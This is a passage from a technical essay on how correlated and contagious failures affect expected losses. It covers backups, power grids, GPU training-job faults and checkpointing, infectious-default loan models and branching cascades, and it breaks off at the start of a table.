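The same rule applies to larger holdings of interchangeable units, where the cost depends only on how many fail. Bunching raises the expected cost if each further failure costs more than the last, and lowers it if each costs less. Suppose the chance of failure varies from year to year, as in the model with good and bad years. If each further failure costs more, a year's expected cost rises more and more steeply with that year's chance of failure, so the extra cost of bad years exceeds the savings in good ones. The same reasoning covers fully correlated units, whose chance of failure in any year is either 0 or 1.

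In the office with one technician, each additional crash on the same morning adds more lost time than the one before. If N computers crash and each repair takes 15 minutes, the last one repaired is out of use for N quarter-hours, and the office loses N(N + 1)/8 machine-hours in total. The table gives the average loss for 100 computers that each have a 0.1 chance of crashing. The last column is for an office with 20 spare computers, which is affected only by crashes beyond the 20th.

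| Pattern of failures | Expected failures | Expected machine-hours lost | Expected shortfall with 20 spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 15 | 0.001 |
| ρ = 0.2, good and bad years | 10 | 37 | 3.3 |
| ρ = 0.2, sometimes a shared fate | 10 | 37 | 1.6 |
| ρ = 1 | 10 | 126 | 8 |

The two patterns with ρ = 0.2 result in the same average number of machine-hours because the average of N² depends only on the mean and variance. The average shortfall differs because it depends on how often more than 20 computers crash and how far the number exceeds 20. For most curved costs, an owner therefore needs to know more than ρ.

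It is also common for additional failures to cost less than the first. If each incident has a fixed cost, like the one that made data-centre engineers prefer rare, large losses, the first failure incurs the whole cost and further failures in the same incident add nothing.

### Backups and parts in series

Suppose a site has three generators and needs only one. The first two failures cause no loss, and the third causes a blackout. If each generator fails with probability p = 0.1, the chance of a blackout is 0.1³ = 0.001 when failures are independent and 0.1 when the generators always fail together.

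Suppose a machine needs all three of its parts, and each part has a 0.1 chance of failing. The first failure stops the machine, and later ones make no difference. The chance of a stoppage is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 if failures are independent, but only 0.1 if the parts always fail together. The expected number of failures is 0.3 whether or not the failures are correlated.

| Pattern of failures | All three backups fail | All four backups fail | At least one of three parts fails |
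|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.271 |
| ρ = 0.2, good and bad years | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.227 |
| ρ = 0.2, sometimes a shared fate | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.237 |
| ρ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Correlation always makes these backups less reliable, but it can make another one more valuable. A fourth independent generator lowers the chance of a blackout by only 0.0009, because three are already very safe. In the model with good and bad years, a fourth generator lowers the chance by about 0.006, so the owner has more reason to buy it, though it would be useless if all the generators always failed together.

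The rule does not determine whether correlation raises or lowers expected cost when the failure that adds the most cost is neither the first nor the last. For example, some safety systems follow the majority of three computers, so the system fails when a second computer fails. If each computer has a 0.1 chance of failing, the chance of at least two failures is 0.028 if they fail independently and 0.1 if they fail together. If each has a 0.6 chance, the corresponding figures are 0.648 and 0.6, so correlation makes system failure less likely.

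Copies of a program share all its faults, so designers of safety systems sometimes ask separate teams to write different versions. The system then fails only if every version fails on the same input. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, explain why this is attractive. If failures were independent, three versions that each failed on one input in 100 would fail together on one in a million.

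In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, pairs of separately written programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, though much less often than an average single program failed. A second version was therefore worthwhile, but multiplying the two failure rates, which assumes independence, greatly exaggerated its benefit.

Salako and Strigini describe Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose one input in ten is hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 100, but all three fail together on one in 10,000. That is a hundred times more often than if they failed independently, even if the teams never spoke to one another. Littlewood and Miller later pointed out that teams using different methods may find different inputs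 hard, so their versions could fail together less often than if they failed independently.

Teams that are kept apart also cannot help each other correct a shared error in the specification, which would make every version more reliable. But teams that talk can also pass on mistakes. Talking may therefore lower p and raise ρ, and the better policy is whichever makes it less likely that all versions fail. Boeing decided against diverse application software for its 777, reportedly because isolating the teams would have hindered communication.

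### The Nordic power grid

In a power grid, several lines may serve a city as backups for one another, while a village may depend on two lines in series. Whether correlated line failures raise the expected loss therefore depends on how the grid combines these two arrangements.

In *Correlated Failures of Power Systems*, Andreasson, Amin and colleagues tested this on a model of the Nordic grid with 717 power lines and 470 buses (the points where lines, power stations and customers connect). They measured damage by load shed, the demand that the operator must leave unserved to keep the grid within safe limits. For each set of failed lines, a program found the smallest possible load shed, so the results assume that the operator responds perfectly.

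Grid operators don't publish most of the necessary data, so the researchers estimated demand from population, and line capacity from a few known cross-border lines. They raised the capacity of seven lines until the model could meet peak demand. They then removed each line in turn, using average daily peaks in demand. Only 51 of the 717 removals caused any load to be shed, and none shed more than 1.6% of total demand.

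In the main experiment, each line had a 0.02 chance of failing, so about 14 failed on average. The researchers raised the covariance between every pair of lines from 0 to 0.016 in steps of 0.004, running 1,000 simulations at each value. Covariance is the chance that both lines fail minus the product of their separate chances, or q − p² in the earlier notation. Dividing it by p(1 − p) = 0.0196 gives the correlation ρ, which ranges from 0 to about 0.82 and is almost exactly 0.2 at the first step above zero.

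Both the mean and the standard deviation of the load shed rose with the covariance. The researchers plot the results as curves on an axis from 500 to 4,500 megawatts. They report a sampling error below 7% with 95% certainty, but their formula divides the error by the region's total demand, so it could be a much larger percentage of the average load shed. The standard deviation gives a more useful limit on the error. If it is at most 4,500 megawatts, the standard error of a mean over 1,000 runs is at most about 140 megawatts.

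Andreasson and colleagues report a much larger effect on the mean in another experiment, where only lines that met at the same bus had correlated failures. This comparison is less reliable, because the two highest settings are impossible as described. If three lines A, B and C are in a row, and A and C don't meet, then at a covariance of 0.012, A and B must both fail with probability 0.0124, and so must B and C. Since B fails with probability only 0.02, these events must overlap, and all three lines must fail together with probability at least 0.0048. But A and C are supposed to be uncorrelated, so they can both fail with probability only 0.0004, which is too low. The simulations at those settings must have used some other pattern of failures.

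The researchers also prove a sufficient condition for correlation to raise the expected load shed. Suppose a grid can lose any k lines without shedding load, and losing more than k always sheds the same amount, c. If the chance that a particular set of k + 1 lines all fail rises by some amount, and the joint failure chances of all other sets stay the same, the expected load shed rises by c times that amount. Three backup generators meet this condition with k = 2. The Nordic model doesn't meet it exactly, because some single failures shed load and large failures shed more than small ones, so the evidence for that grid comes from the simulations.

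Their counterexample has only two lines, which connect a power station to a junction and the junction to a customer. The customer loses power if either line fails. Adding the two lines' chances of failing counts the double failure twice, so the chance of losing power is

2p − q = 2p − p² − covariance.

With p = 0.02, the expected load shed falls from 0.0396 to 0.0236 as the covariance rises from 0 to 0.016. The paper gives it as 1 minus the covariance, which correctly falls as the covariance rises but would imply an almost certain blackout.

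The difference between the two grids comes mostly from the safety margin. Engineers usually design large grids to withstand the loss of any one line, so the first failure causes little loss and later ones cause more, whereas the two-line grid has no margin. The Nordic simulations probably understate the danger of losing many lines, since they leave out lines that fail when earlier failures overload them.

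### Repair prices and slices of loan pools

Repairs often cost more after a disaster because many owners need the same builders and materials at once. Insurers call this demand surge. If replacing a failed unit in the running example normally costs 1 but costs 1.3 in a bad year, the expected bill for 100 units is (5 × 4 + 40 × 1.3)/6 = 12, compared with 10 at a constant price.

This surcharge makes each unit worth less, but it is not necessarily a reason to hold fewer. The owner of a single unit also pays the higher price in a bad year, because the price depends on the damage across the whole region. At a purchase price of 0.85, the expected profit per unit falls from 0.05 to 0.03 whether the owner has one unit or a thousand. The size of the holding matters only if it is large enough to raise the price of repairs by itself, because each additional unit then makes the others more expensive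 to repair.

In a loan pool, whether correlation raises or lowers the expected loss can depend on which investors bear the loss. In the pool of 40 bonds described earlier, correlation raised the expected loss for senior investors and lowered it for equity investors. This happened because senior investors lose nothing from the first 20 defaults, while equity investors bear the losses from early defaults but none after the 14th.

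Pagnoncelli and Cifuentes compare two pools that have almost the same expected loss for senior investors. One has a default probability of 12%, a correlation of 0.1 and an expected senior loss of 0.51%. The other has a default probability of 43%, no correlation and an expected senior loss of 0.59%. Adding a correlation of 0.1 therefore raised the expected senior loss about as much as more than tripling the default probability.

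That result depends heavily on the model, in which the bonds sometimes all default or all survive together. The 0.51% comes almost entirely from a 1.2% chance that every bond defaults. If the default probability were instead 35% in one year out of six and about 7.4% in the others, the average would still be 12% and the correlation would still be 0.1. But the expected senior loss would be only about 0.01%, because more than 20 defaults are unlikely even in a bad year.

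### Jobs that stop when one machine fails

Expected loss can also grow faster than the holding when failures are independent. Developers usually train a large AI model on thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation. These work in lockstep, so a fault in one typically stops them all.

If each of n machines has λ faults an hour, the job stops nλ times an hour on average. If every stop leaves n machines idle for r hours, the expected idle time is n × λ × n × r = λrn² machine-hours per hour. Doubling the size of the job doubles both the number of stops and the machine-hours lost in each one, so the total loss quadruples. Large jobs can fail often even when their parts are very reliable. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that the first failure in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably come within half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average.

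Correlation between faults would reduce the loss here, because the job needs all its parts to run, so ten simultaneous faults stop it once instead of ten times. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) gives an example on a smaller scale, for a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs in groups of 64, where one fault disables a whole group. If 0.1% of the GPUs (about 33) fail in scattered places, the cluster loses 6% of its capacity, but it would lose only 0.2% if they were all in one group.

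Recent training runs show how much time such stops waste. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 6,144 GPUs that lasted 21.9 days and needed 103 recoveries. The job typically resumed after about ten minutes but took another 50 minutes to return to 95% of its normal speed. Several power failures disabled the entire fleet. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much less wasted time in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from Meta for a job on about 32,000 GPUs and estimates for one on 100,000.

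| GPUs | Conditions | Productive share of time |
|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | Whole run, including 1.7 days of other uses | 77% |
| 6,144 | Last fifth of the training steps, after fixes | 92% |
| 9,600 | Three months | up to 97% |
| 32,000 | Recurring job | 95–97% |
| 100,000 | Estimate, all GPUs restart after a fault | 44% |
| 100,000 | Estimate, only one group restarts | 80% |

The smallest of these jobs wasted more time than the next two larger ones, so up to about 32,000 GPUs, good engineering seems to matter more than scale. At 100,000 GPUs, the effect of scale is hard to avoid. Salpekar and colleagues expect a fault every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart, which leaves eight minutes of work. Their fault rate may be pessimistic, because at the 32,000-GPU job's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a 100,000-GPU job with eight GPUs per server would stop about every 50 minutes.

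*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) projects a fault every 30 minutes at 96,000 GPUs and every five minutes at 600,000. It also expects restarts to take longer in larger clusters, because the GPUs must re-establish their connections. A restart at 600,000 GPUs might take over an hour, so new faults would keep occurring before the job had recovered from the last one.

### Checkpoints, spares and smaller groups

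Operators limit the damage by saving the state of the job at regular intervals, which engineers call checkpointing. After a fault, the job repeats only the work done since the last checkpoint, on average half an interval. If checkpoints are T hours apart and each pauses the job for w hours, the share of time lost to repeated work and pauses is

λnT/2 + w/T.

More frequent checkpoints reduce the first term and increase the second. The interval that minimizes their sum is √(2w/(λn)), and the share lost is then √(2wλn). *Checkmate* (2025) derives this result and applies it to the training of Meta's Llama 3. The total waste is n times this share, so it grows as n to the power 1.5 instead of n². A job four times as large therefore wastes eight times as many GPU-hours, instead of the sixteen times that n² growth would imply.

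Llama 3's training run used 16,384 GPUs and had about one fault per 50,000 GPU-hours. *Checkmate* estimates that saving the model takes 1.2 seconds. If each checkpoint paused the job for that long, the best interval between checkpoints would be 2.7 minutes, and about 1.5% of running time would be lost. With the same pause, the loss at 100,000 GPUs would be under 4%. Wan and colleagues saved the state after every training step, with an overhead of less than 0.9%.

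The exact interval between saves may not matter much for smaller jobs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a job on 60 servers, each with eight GPUs, that stopped abnormally about every 56 hours and lost an average of 0.98 hours of work each time. For most of the run, the operators saved the state every 134 minutes, although the formula gives an optimum of 45. Lablup puts the overhead at 2.2% of the time. The operators later shortened the interval to 82 minutes, which reduced the overhead to 1.8%, close to the minimum of 1.7%.

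Spare machines, unlike checkpoints, can shorten the restart itself, because the operator doesn't have to look for replacements. Wan and colleagues keep enough spares running to cover 99% of cases, which means two for a job on 128 machines and four for a job on 1,024. If faults are mostly independent, a larger job needs fewer spares in proportion to its size. But a failed network switch can disable 32 machines at once, far more than the spares can replace. Correlation harms the job in this respect, even though it reduces the number of stops.

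Lablup's cluster had three spare servers, but operators often filled those places with suspect machines to keep them out of the main job. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. The shortage of spares limited automatic recovery, and only four of 12 series of automatic restarts resumed training.

Salpekar and colleagues instead divide the job into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, all groups stop for about three minutes, and then 11 continue while the twelfth recovers for another seven minutes. The productive share is (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80%. The formula in the paper has 11/18 in place of 11/12, but that would give 68%. The timings come from a single test on 98,000 GPUs in which the researchers deliberately stopped one group, so real faults may take longer to handle.

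Without such measures, a job can be too large. Suppose that any fault stops every GPU for r hours, and that a fault during a restart makes the restart begin again. The job is then productive only if no GPU has failed in the last r hours, which has probability e^(−λnr) if faults are independent. Its total output is proportional to

n × e^(−λnr),

which is greatest at n = 1/(λr). With a fault every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs and a ten-minute restart, the maximum is at 180,000 GPUs. If restart times grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, it is at about 95,000.

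Buying one more GPU can be a poor purchase well before that point. With ten-minute restarts, adding a GPU to a job of 100,000 adds only about a quarter as much work as it would if nothing failed. If the GPU costs more than that work is worth, a risk-neutral owner would stop buying, even though the faults are independent. But the limit applies to the size of one job, not to the number of GPUs the owner has. An owner with 360,000 GPUs could run two jobs of 180,000, and a fault in one would not stop the other.

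## When one failure directly causes others

Unlike correlation alone, contagion raises each unit's chance of failing. Every unit an owner adds can fail and cause others to fail, so the existing units become less safe as the holding grows.

*Infectious defaults* (Davis and Lo, 2001) models how one default can directly cause others in large bond portfolios, as an alternative to Moody's diversity score. Each unit fails on its own with probability p, independently of the others. Each of these direct failures then infects each of the other units with probability q, again independently, and an infected unit also fails. Infected units don't infect others, so the model leaves out longer chains of failures.

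To survive, a unit must avoid failing directly, which has probability 1 − p. It must also escape infection by every other unit. A given other unit fails directly and infects it with probability pq, so the chance of escaping all n − 1 of them is (1 − pq)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that a unit fails, either directly or by infection, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)(1 − pq)ⁿ⁻¹.

The expected loss is still n times this chance, but the chance now rises with n. The table uses p = 0.02, lower than the usual 0.1, and q = 0.05.

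| Units | Chance that a unit fails | Expected failures without infection | Expected failures with infection | Expected survivors with infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 0.2 | 0.29 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 11% | 2 | 11 | 89 |
| 500 | 41% | 10 | 203 | 297 |
| 1,000 | 64% | 20 | 639 | 361 |
| 2,000 | 87% | 40 | 1,735 | 265 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 100 | 4,967 | 33 |

The number of direct failures grows in proportion to n, and so does the number of units each can infect, so infections at first grow roughly with n². A holding of 100 units loses 39 times as much as a holding of 10. The growth slows in very large holdings because few healthy units are left to infect.

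Infection doesn't make a loss-free period less likely, because an infection needs a direct failure to start it. Torri, Giacometti and Farina (2026) prove this for a similar model in *Modeling portfolio loss distribution under infectious defaults and immunization*. With 100 units, the chance of no failures is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, whatever q is.

### When to stop taking free units

The expected number of survivors is n(1 − p)(1 − pq)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding one unit multiplies this by (1 − pq)(n + 1)/n, which is greater than 1 only while n + 1 is less than 1/(pq). In the example, 1/(pq) is 1,000, so the thousandth unit adds nothing on average and each later unit lowers the expected number of survivors. Even a risk-neutral agent should therefore refuse further units after the thousandth, even if they are free.

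At the peak, each unit faces about one infection on average, and its chance of avoiding infection is about 1/e, or 37%. An owner with a holding of the best size therefore still loses, on average, almost two thirds of it each period.

The location of the peak depends only on the product pq. If q were 0.001 instead of 0.05, the peak would be at 50,000 units. With the usual p of 0.1 and q = 0.05, it would be at 200 units.

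The argument that a free unit can't hurt its owner assumed that its failure harms no other unit. Without that assumption, the owner has to compare two amounts:

- the chance that the new unit itself survives
- the expected number of existing units that it destroys and that would otherwise have survived.

In Davis and Lo's model, the new unit lowers each existing unit's chance of survival by a fraction pq. An owner of 100 units who adds another gains 0.887 from the new unit's survival and loses 0.089 from harm to the others. For an owner of 500 units, the gain is 0.594 and the loss is 0.297. For an owner of 999, both are 0.361. The same test works for any kind of contagion, although the loss may be harder to calculate.

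If units have a price, the gain from adding one must exceed the harm to the others by at least that price. At 0.85 per unit, a risk-neutral owner should stop at 70 units, with an expected profit of about 4.5. The 71st unit would have a 91% chance of surviving, but the harm it does to the other units would bring its net gain below its price. An owner who ignored that harm would keep buying up to 143 units, where the expected profit would be almost zero.

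Separate owners would make this mistake because each would bear only a small part of the harm. If 143 people each owned one unit, none would have had a reason to decline it. A single owner of all the units bears all of the harm and so has more reason to hold back. But declining a unit protects the others only if it keeps that unit out of their reach. A landowner who decides against building another house is no safer if a neighbour builds one on the same spot.

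The harm also depends on how many units are present and able to infect others, which can be fewer than the number owned. Someone with 2,000 units could raise the expected number of survivors from 265 to 361 by scrapping half of them before the period began. If scrapping or safe storage is free, accepting more units can't leave the owner worse off, because the owner can always undo the acquisition.

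### Limits on what one failure can reach

The peak exists because every unit can infect every other unit, no matter how many there are. Rullière, Dorobantu and Cousin (2018), in *An extension of Davis and Lo's contagion model*, warn that this could produce too many infections if the number of firms grows and the other parameters stay the same.

If each unit instead has ten neighbours and can infect only those, its chance of failing is 1 − 0.98 × 0.999¹⁰, or about 3%, in a holding of any size. On average, a holding of 1,000 units loses about 30 and a holding of 10,000 loses about 300. This loss is about 50% higher than it would be without infection, but it grows in proportion to the holding's size, so each new unit adds about 0.97 survivors on average.

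The number of neighbours each house has depends on how the holding grows. An owner who expands from 100 houses to 1,000 can keep that number constant by using ten times as much land. Fitting all 1,000 onto the original land would give each house about ten times as many neighbours, and the results would be closer to those in the first table.

The neighbours don't have to be the same units every time. If a failed unit can infect any other but infects only five on average, then q falls as n rises, and each unit's chance of failing also levels off. This levelling off depends on how many units one failure brings down.

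Rullière and colleagues also consider units that fail only after two infections. In one of their examples, each of ten firms defaults directly with probability p = 0.1 and, if it does, infects each other firm with probability q = 0.2. In the first period, an average of about 2.5 firms default if one infection is enough and 1.1 if two are necessary, compared with 1 without infection.

In a small holding, requiring two infections almost removes the effect of contagion on the mean. The expected number of survivors still peaks as the holding grows, because in a large enough holding most units receive two infections anyway. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.05, the peak moves from 361 survivors in a holding of 1,000 units to about 820 in a holding of about 1,600.

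### Partial immunity

Some units may withstand infection altogether, as a computer with a security patch or a house with a fireproof roof might. In the model by Torri and colleagues, each unit is immune with probability u. Each direct failure is infectious with probability v, and if there is at least one infectious failure, every unit that isn't immune fails. A unit's total chance of failing is

p + (1 − p)(1 − u)[1 − (1 − pv)ⁿ⁻¹].

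As n grows, the expression in square brackets approaches 1, and a unit's chance of failing levels off at p + (1 − p)(1 − u). Suppose half the units are immune, with p = 0.02 and v = 0.05. The expected loss is then 330 units out of 1,000 and about 5,100 out of 10,000. Beyond a few thousand units, the expected loss grows almost linearly, and each new unit adds 0.49 survivors on average.

Much less immunity is enough to remove the peak. Differentiating the expected number of survivors shows that it never falls as the holding grows if u is above about 0.12. If u is lower, the number rises, falls and then rises again. With 5% immunity, it reaches about 395 at 1,170 units, drops to about 264 at 4,060 and passes 395 again at about 8,000. An owner offered 3,000 free units should therefore take only 1,170, while one offered 10,000 should take them all.

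With no immunity and v equal to q, this formula gives the same mean loss as Davis and Lo's, but the losses are spread very differently. In Davis and Lo's model, an owner of 1,000 units usually loses between about 475 and 800. In the model by Torri and colleagues, the owner loses everything in 63% of periods and only about 19 units in the rest, though the average is 639 in both models. An owner who needs 100 surviving units to stay in business would almost always have them in Davis and Lo's model but would usually be ruined in the model by Torri and colleagues.

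### Isolated blocks

An owner can also limit infection by dividing the holding into blocks that can't infect one another. Each block then behaves like a small holding. Ten blocks of 100 units lose 10 × 11.2 = 112 on average, compared with 639 for a single block of 1,000.

Isolation also costs money, since it can require land for firebreaks or a separate network for each site. The last column of the table assumes that every block costs 10, the value of ten units.

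| Arrangement of 1,000 units | Expected failures | Failures plus cost of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 block of 1,000 | 639 | 649 |
| 10 blocks of 100 | 112 | 212 |
| 100 blocks of 10 | 29 | 1,029 |
| 1,000 blocks of 1 | 20 | 10,020 |

The first few divisions prevent most of the infections, and further ones save little. If a block costs F, the best block size is roughly √(F/(pq)), which here is 100 units. This size doesn't depend on n, so a larger holding needs more blocks of the same size. The total cost is about 0.21 per unit for both 1,000 and 100,000 units. Free units are therefore still worth about 0.79 each, and the owner has no reason to stop adding them.

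Contagion thus limits the size of a block, but it doesn't limit the number of blocks unless isolating them is very expensive. A block of 1,000 free units has 361 survivors on average, so adding another such block is worthwhile as long as isolating it costs less than 361 surviving units are worth.

A less obvious drawback of isolating units is that they can't help one another. In *Risk-sharing and contagion in networks*, Cabrales, Gottardi and Vega-Redondo (2017) model financial firms that hold claims on one another's projects. When a shock hits one firm's project, the firms linked to it bear part of the loss. This can save the first firm, but it can also cause the others to fail.

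Suppose that ten firms can each absorb a loss of 1, and that a shock hits one of them. A shock of 5 would make that firm fail on its own, but if all ten share the loss equally, each loses 0.5 and they all survive. If the shock is 50, each loses 5 and they all fail, when only one would have failed without sharing. Sharing leads to fewer failures on average if less than one shock in ten is that large.

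Cabrales and colleagues look for the arrangement with the fewest expected defaults. Linking all the firms is best if large shocks are rare enough, and the smallest possible groups are best if large shocks are common enough. For some shock distributions in between, groups of intermediate size are best, and for others, links of unequal strength are. They also find that firms should group with others facing the same kind of risk, because a group that suits a firm with mostly small shocks is too large for one with many severe shocks.

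When groups of intermediate size are best, firms that choose their own partners tend to form some groups that are too large and leave one that is too small. A single owner can avoid this because it decides how to group all its units, so in this respect a large holder is better able to control contagion than many small ones.

Even a very capable holder couldn't always use isolation, because some units are valuable for their connections. A bank that doesn't lend to other banks is safe from their defaults but gives up that business, and a GPU that can't communicate with the rest of a training job is useless to that job. The holder must also know how failures can spread. Ten data centres in different countries are not isolated if one administrator's password opens them all, and an owner who manages every site from one place may create such a link without noticing. Isolation also doesn't protect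 against a shared cause, such as a faulty update.

These difficulties would restore the peak only if every new unit endangered a growing number of others despite the owner's efforts to separate them. That may happen in a particular network, but it doesn't follow from the holding's size.

### Units that rescue others

Neighbours can also make a unit safer. In Sakata, Hisakado and Mori's *Infectious Default Model with Recovery and Continuous Limits*, each unit that doesn't fail directly can rescue each failing unit with probability q′. A unit's total chance of failing becomes

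p[1 − q′(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − p)[1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ⁻¹].

The first term is the chance that a unit fails directly and no other unit rescues it. The second is the chance that it doesn't fail directly but another unit infects it. With p = 0.02 and both q and q′ equal to 0.05, an average of 9.3 out of 100 units fail, compared with 11.2 without rescue. Out of 1,000 units, an average of 619 fail, compared with 639 without rescue.

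Rescue makes little difference because the model allows it only for direct failures, which are a small share of all failures in a large holding, and because a rescued unit still infects others. In an extremely large holding, infection therefore destroys almost all the units that were initially healthy, and nearly all the survivors are units that failed directly and were rescued.

The losses therefore depend heavily on whether rescue or infection comes first. If rescue came first and a rescued unit infected no others, a holding of 100 units would lose fewer than 0.1 on average. A holding of 1,000 would lose almost none, because hundreds of other units could rescue each failing one. Growth would then make each unit safer, just as scattered copies of data were safer when more servers could share the repairs.

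In this model, a healthy unit can rescue any number of others without harm to itself. In practice, help is usually limited, as it was with the Los Angeles hydrants.

### Models fitted to an observed failure rate

Many studies of contagion in finance find no effect on expected loss because of how researchers set up the models. They usually choose parameters that reproduce a default rate observed in data or implied by market prices. That rate already includes any defaults caused by infection, so if researchers assume more infection, they must also assume fewer direct defaults. The mean therefore stays the same, and only the spread and shape of the distribution can change.

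Torri and colleagues use a parameter ω for the share of the default rate that comes from infection. They set the direct default probability, p, to (1 − ω) times the observed rate, then choose the level of immunity so that infection accounts for the rest. For 125 companies with a default rate of 5% and no infection, the expected number of defaults is 6.25, with a standard deviation of 2.4. If ω is 0.6 and each direct default is infectious with probability 0.078, as in their main calibration, the expected number is still 6.25 but the standard deviation is 8.8. Infection occurs in about 18% of periods, and about 25 companies default in those periods, compared with two or three in the others.

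They also compare four models with the same expected loss, 5% of the portfolio, and the same default correlation, 9.7%. They report standard deviations between 3.8% and 7.1% of the portfolio, but these can't all be correct, because the variance formula for 125 identical companies gives about 7% in every case. The models differ only in the shape of the loss distribution.

A fitted model can be adequate for pricing an existing portfolio, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if the portfolio grew, because many combinations of p and q produce the same failure rate at a single size. For example, if portfolios of 100 units lose 11.2 on average, an analyst could explain this in two ways.

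| | No infection | Infection |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.112 | 0.02 |
| q | 0 | 0.05 |
| Expected failures, 100 units | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Standard deviation, 100 units | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Expected failures, 1,000 units | 112 | 639 |

The standard deviation for infection comes from a covariance formula in Mori (2026), *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*. At 100 units, the two explanations differ only in the spread, but their means would differ greatly if the owner bought 900 more units.

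Refitting the model at each size hides the problem. Sakata and colleagues study very large portfolios while holding the default rate fixed, which requires the product pq to shrink in proportion to 1/n. To keep the failure rate at 11.2% with 1,000 units and q = 0.05, an analyst would have to lower p from 0.02 to about 0.0023. This would assume that each unit became almost nine times less likely to fail on its own just because the owner bought more units.

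Even if infection is present, an investor might be able to buy the bonds of every rated company without coming close to the peak, the size beyond which one more holding reduces the expected number of survivors. Mori fits Davis and Lo's model to the annual defaults of companies rated by Moody's between 1920 and 2023 and obtains p = 0.00113 and q = 0.00379. At face value, these figures put the peak at about 230,000 companies, while Moody's rated about 2,600 in an average year. For the riskier, speculative-grade companies alone, the peak would be at about 39,000, compared with an average of about 1,000. The estimates assume that infection explains the clustering of defaults, but a model with a fluctuating economy and no infection fits the same records better.

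## When failures set off chains of further failures

In Davis and Lo's model, infected units fail without infecting others. If infected units can infect others, one direct failure can start a cascade, or chain of failures. The expected loss then depends mainly on how many further failures each failure causes.

### The branching formula

Let λ be the average number of units that each failure directly brings down. One initial failure causes λ further failures on average. Each of those causes another λ, so the next stage has λ² on average, the one after it λ³, and so on. The expected total, including the initial failure, is

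T = 1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + …

Multiplying the series by λ gives the same series without its first term. Therefore λT = T − 1, and

T = 1/(1 − λ).

At λ = 0.5, one initial failure leads to a total of 2 failures, including itself, and at λ = 0.9 it leads to a total of 10. If λ is 1 or more, the terms of the series don't shrink, so the sum is infinite.

Mathematicians call such a chain a branching process and have long used the concept to study family trees and epidemics. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004) applied it to blackouts in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*. They recommend keeping λ below 1 by some margin, though they admit this usually means running a power grid below its full capacity.

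A holding of n units that each fail directly with probability p has about np initial failures, so its expected loss is roughly np/(1 − λ). Suppose each failure can reach only five other units and brings down each with probability 0.1. Each failure then causes an average of λ = 0.5 further failures, whatever the size of the holding, and cascades double the expected loss. With p = 0.02, a holding of 100 units loses about 4 on average, and a holding of 1,000 loses about 40. Each new unit still adds about 0.96 survivors, so the owner has no reason to refuse free units.

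Chain lengths vary widely around the average. If each failure has a small chance of causing each of many other units to fail, 37% of chains stop at the initial failure even at λ = 1. But Dobson and colleagues point out that the chance of a chain of exactly r failures falls only as r^(−3/2) at this threshold. A chain of 200 is therefore about a third as likely as a chain of 100, and rare long chains account for most of the average.

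### When every unit can reach every other

If each failed unit instead brings down each of the others with probability q, λ is about nq and rises as the holding grows. With q = 0.001, the formula multiplies the number of initial failures by about 2 at 500 units and 10 at 900. At 1,000 units λ reaches 1, and the formula no longer applies.

The formula already overestimates at 900 units, where one initial failure leads to about 8 failures on average. It assumes that the number of healthy units never falls, but a growing cascade increasingly hits units that have already failed.

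A better calculation for large holdings starts from z, the share of units that fail by the end. A unit survives only if it doesn't fail directly and none of the nz failed units brings it down, so

1 − z = (1 − p)e^(−nqz).

The table solves this equation for p = 0.02 and q = 0.001.

| Units | λ | Expected failures, branching formula | Expected failures, equation | Expected survivors, equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
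| 100 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 98 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 20 | 19 | 481 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 180 | 109 | 791 |
| 1,000 | 1 | infinite | 188 | 812 |
| 1,500 | 1.5 | none | 906 | 594 |
| 2,000 | 2 | none | 1,607 | 393 |

The equation ignores random variation between cascades, which matters near the threshold. The true averages are about 104 at 900 units and about 175 at 1,000 units, a few percent lower than the equation's results.

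Doubling the holding from 500 to 1,000 units raises the expected loss almost tenfold. Growth this fast can't continue, because the owner of n units can't lose more than n. In very large holdings nearly everything fails, and each new unit adds about one more failure.

Differentiating the equation shows that the expected number of survivors peaks at n = 1/q, where λ = 1. For the same values of p and q, the peak is at 50,000 units with one-step infection, but at only 1,000 when infected units can infect others. Making units more reliable raises the number of survivors but hardly moves the peak, as long as at least a few units fail directly in most periods. Dividing the units into isolated blocks also helps, because it keeps λ small.

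### Units that pass on their load

Failures can also spread because working units have to take over the work of failed ones. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2005), in *A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure*, describe a simple version:

1. Each unit starts with a random load between a minimum and a maximum.
2. A disturbance adds a small amount to every load.
3. Any unit whose load exceeds its limit fails.
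4. Each failure adds a fixed amount, P, to the load of every other unit.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no more units fail.

In their example, each of 1,000 units has a load limit of 1, and both the disturbance and P are 0.0004. If the initial loads are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, each unit has a 0.0004/0.8, or 0.0005, chance of being within 0.0004 of its limit. Each failure therefore causes about 0.5 further failures on average. Raising the minimum load puts more units close to the limit.

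| Average load | Initial loads | λ | Chance of no failures | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
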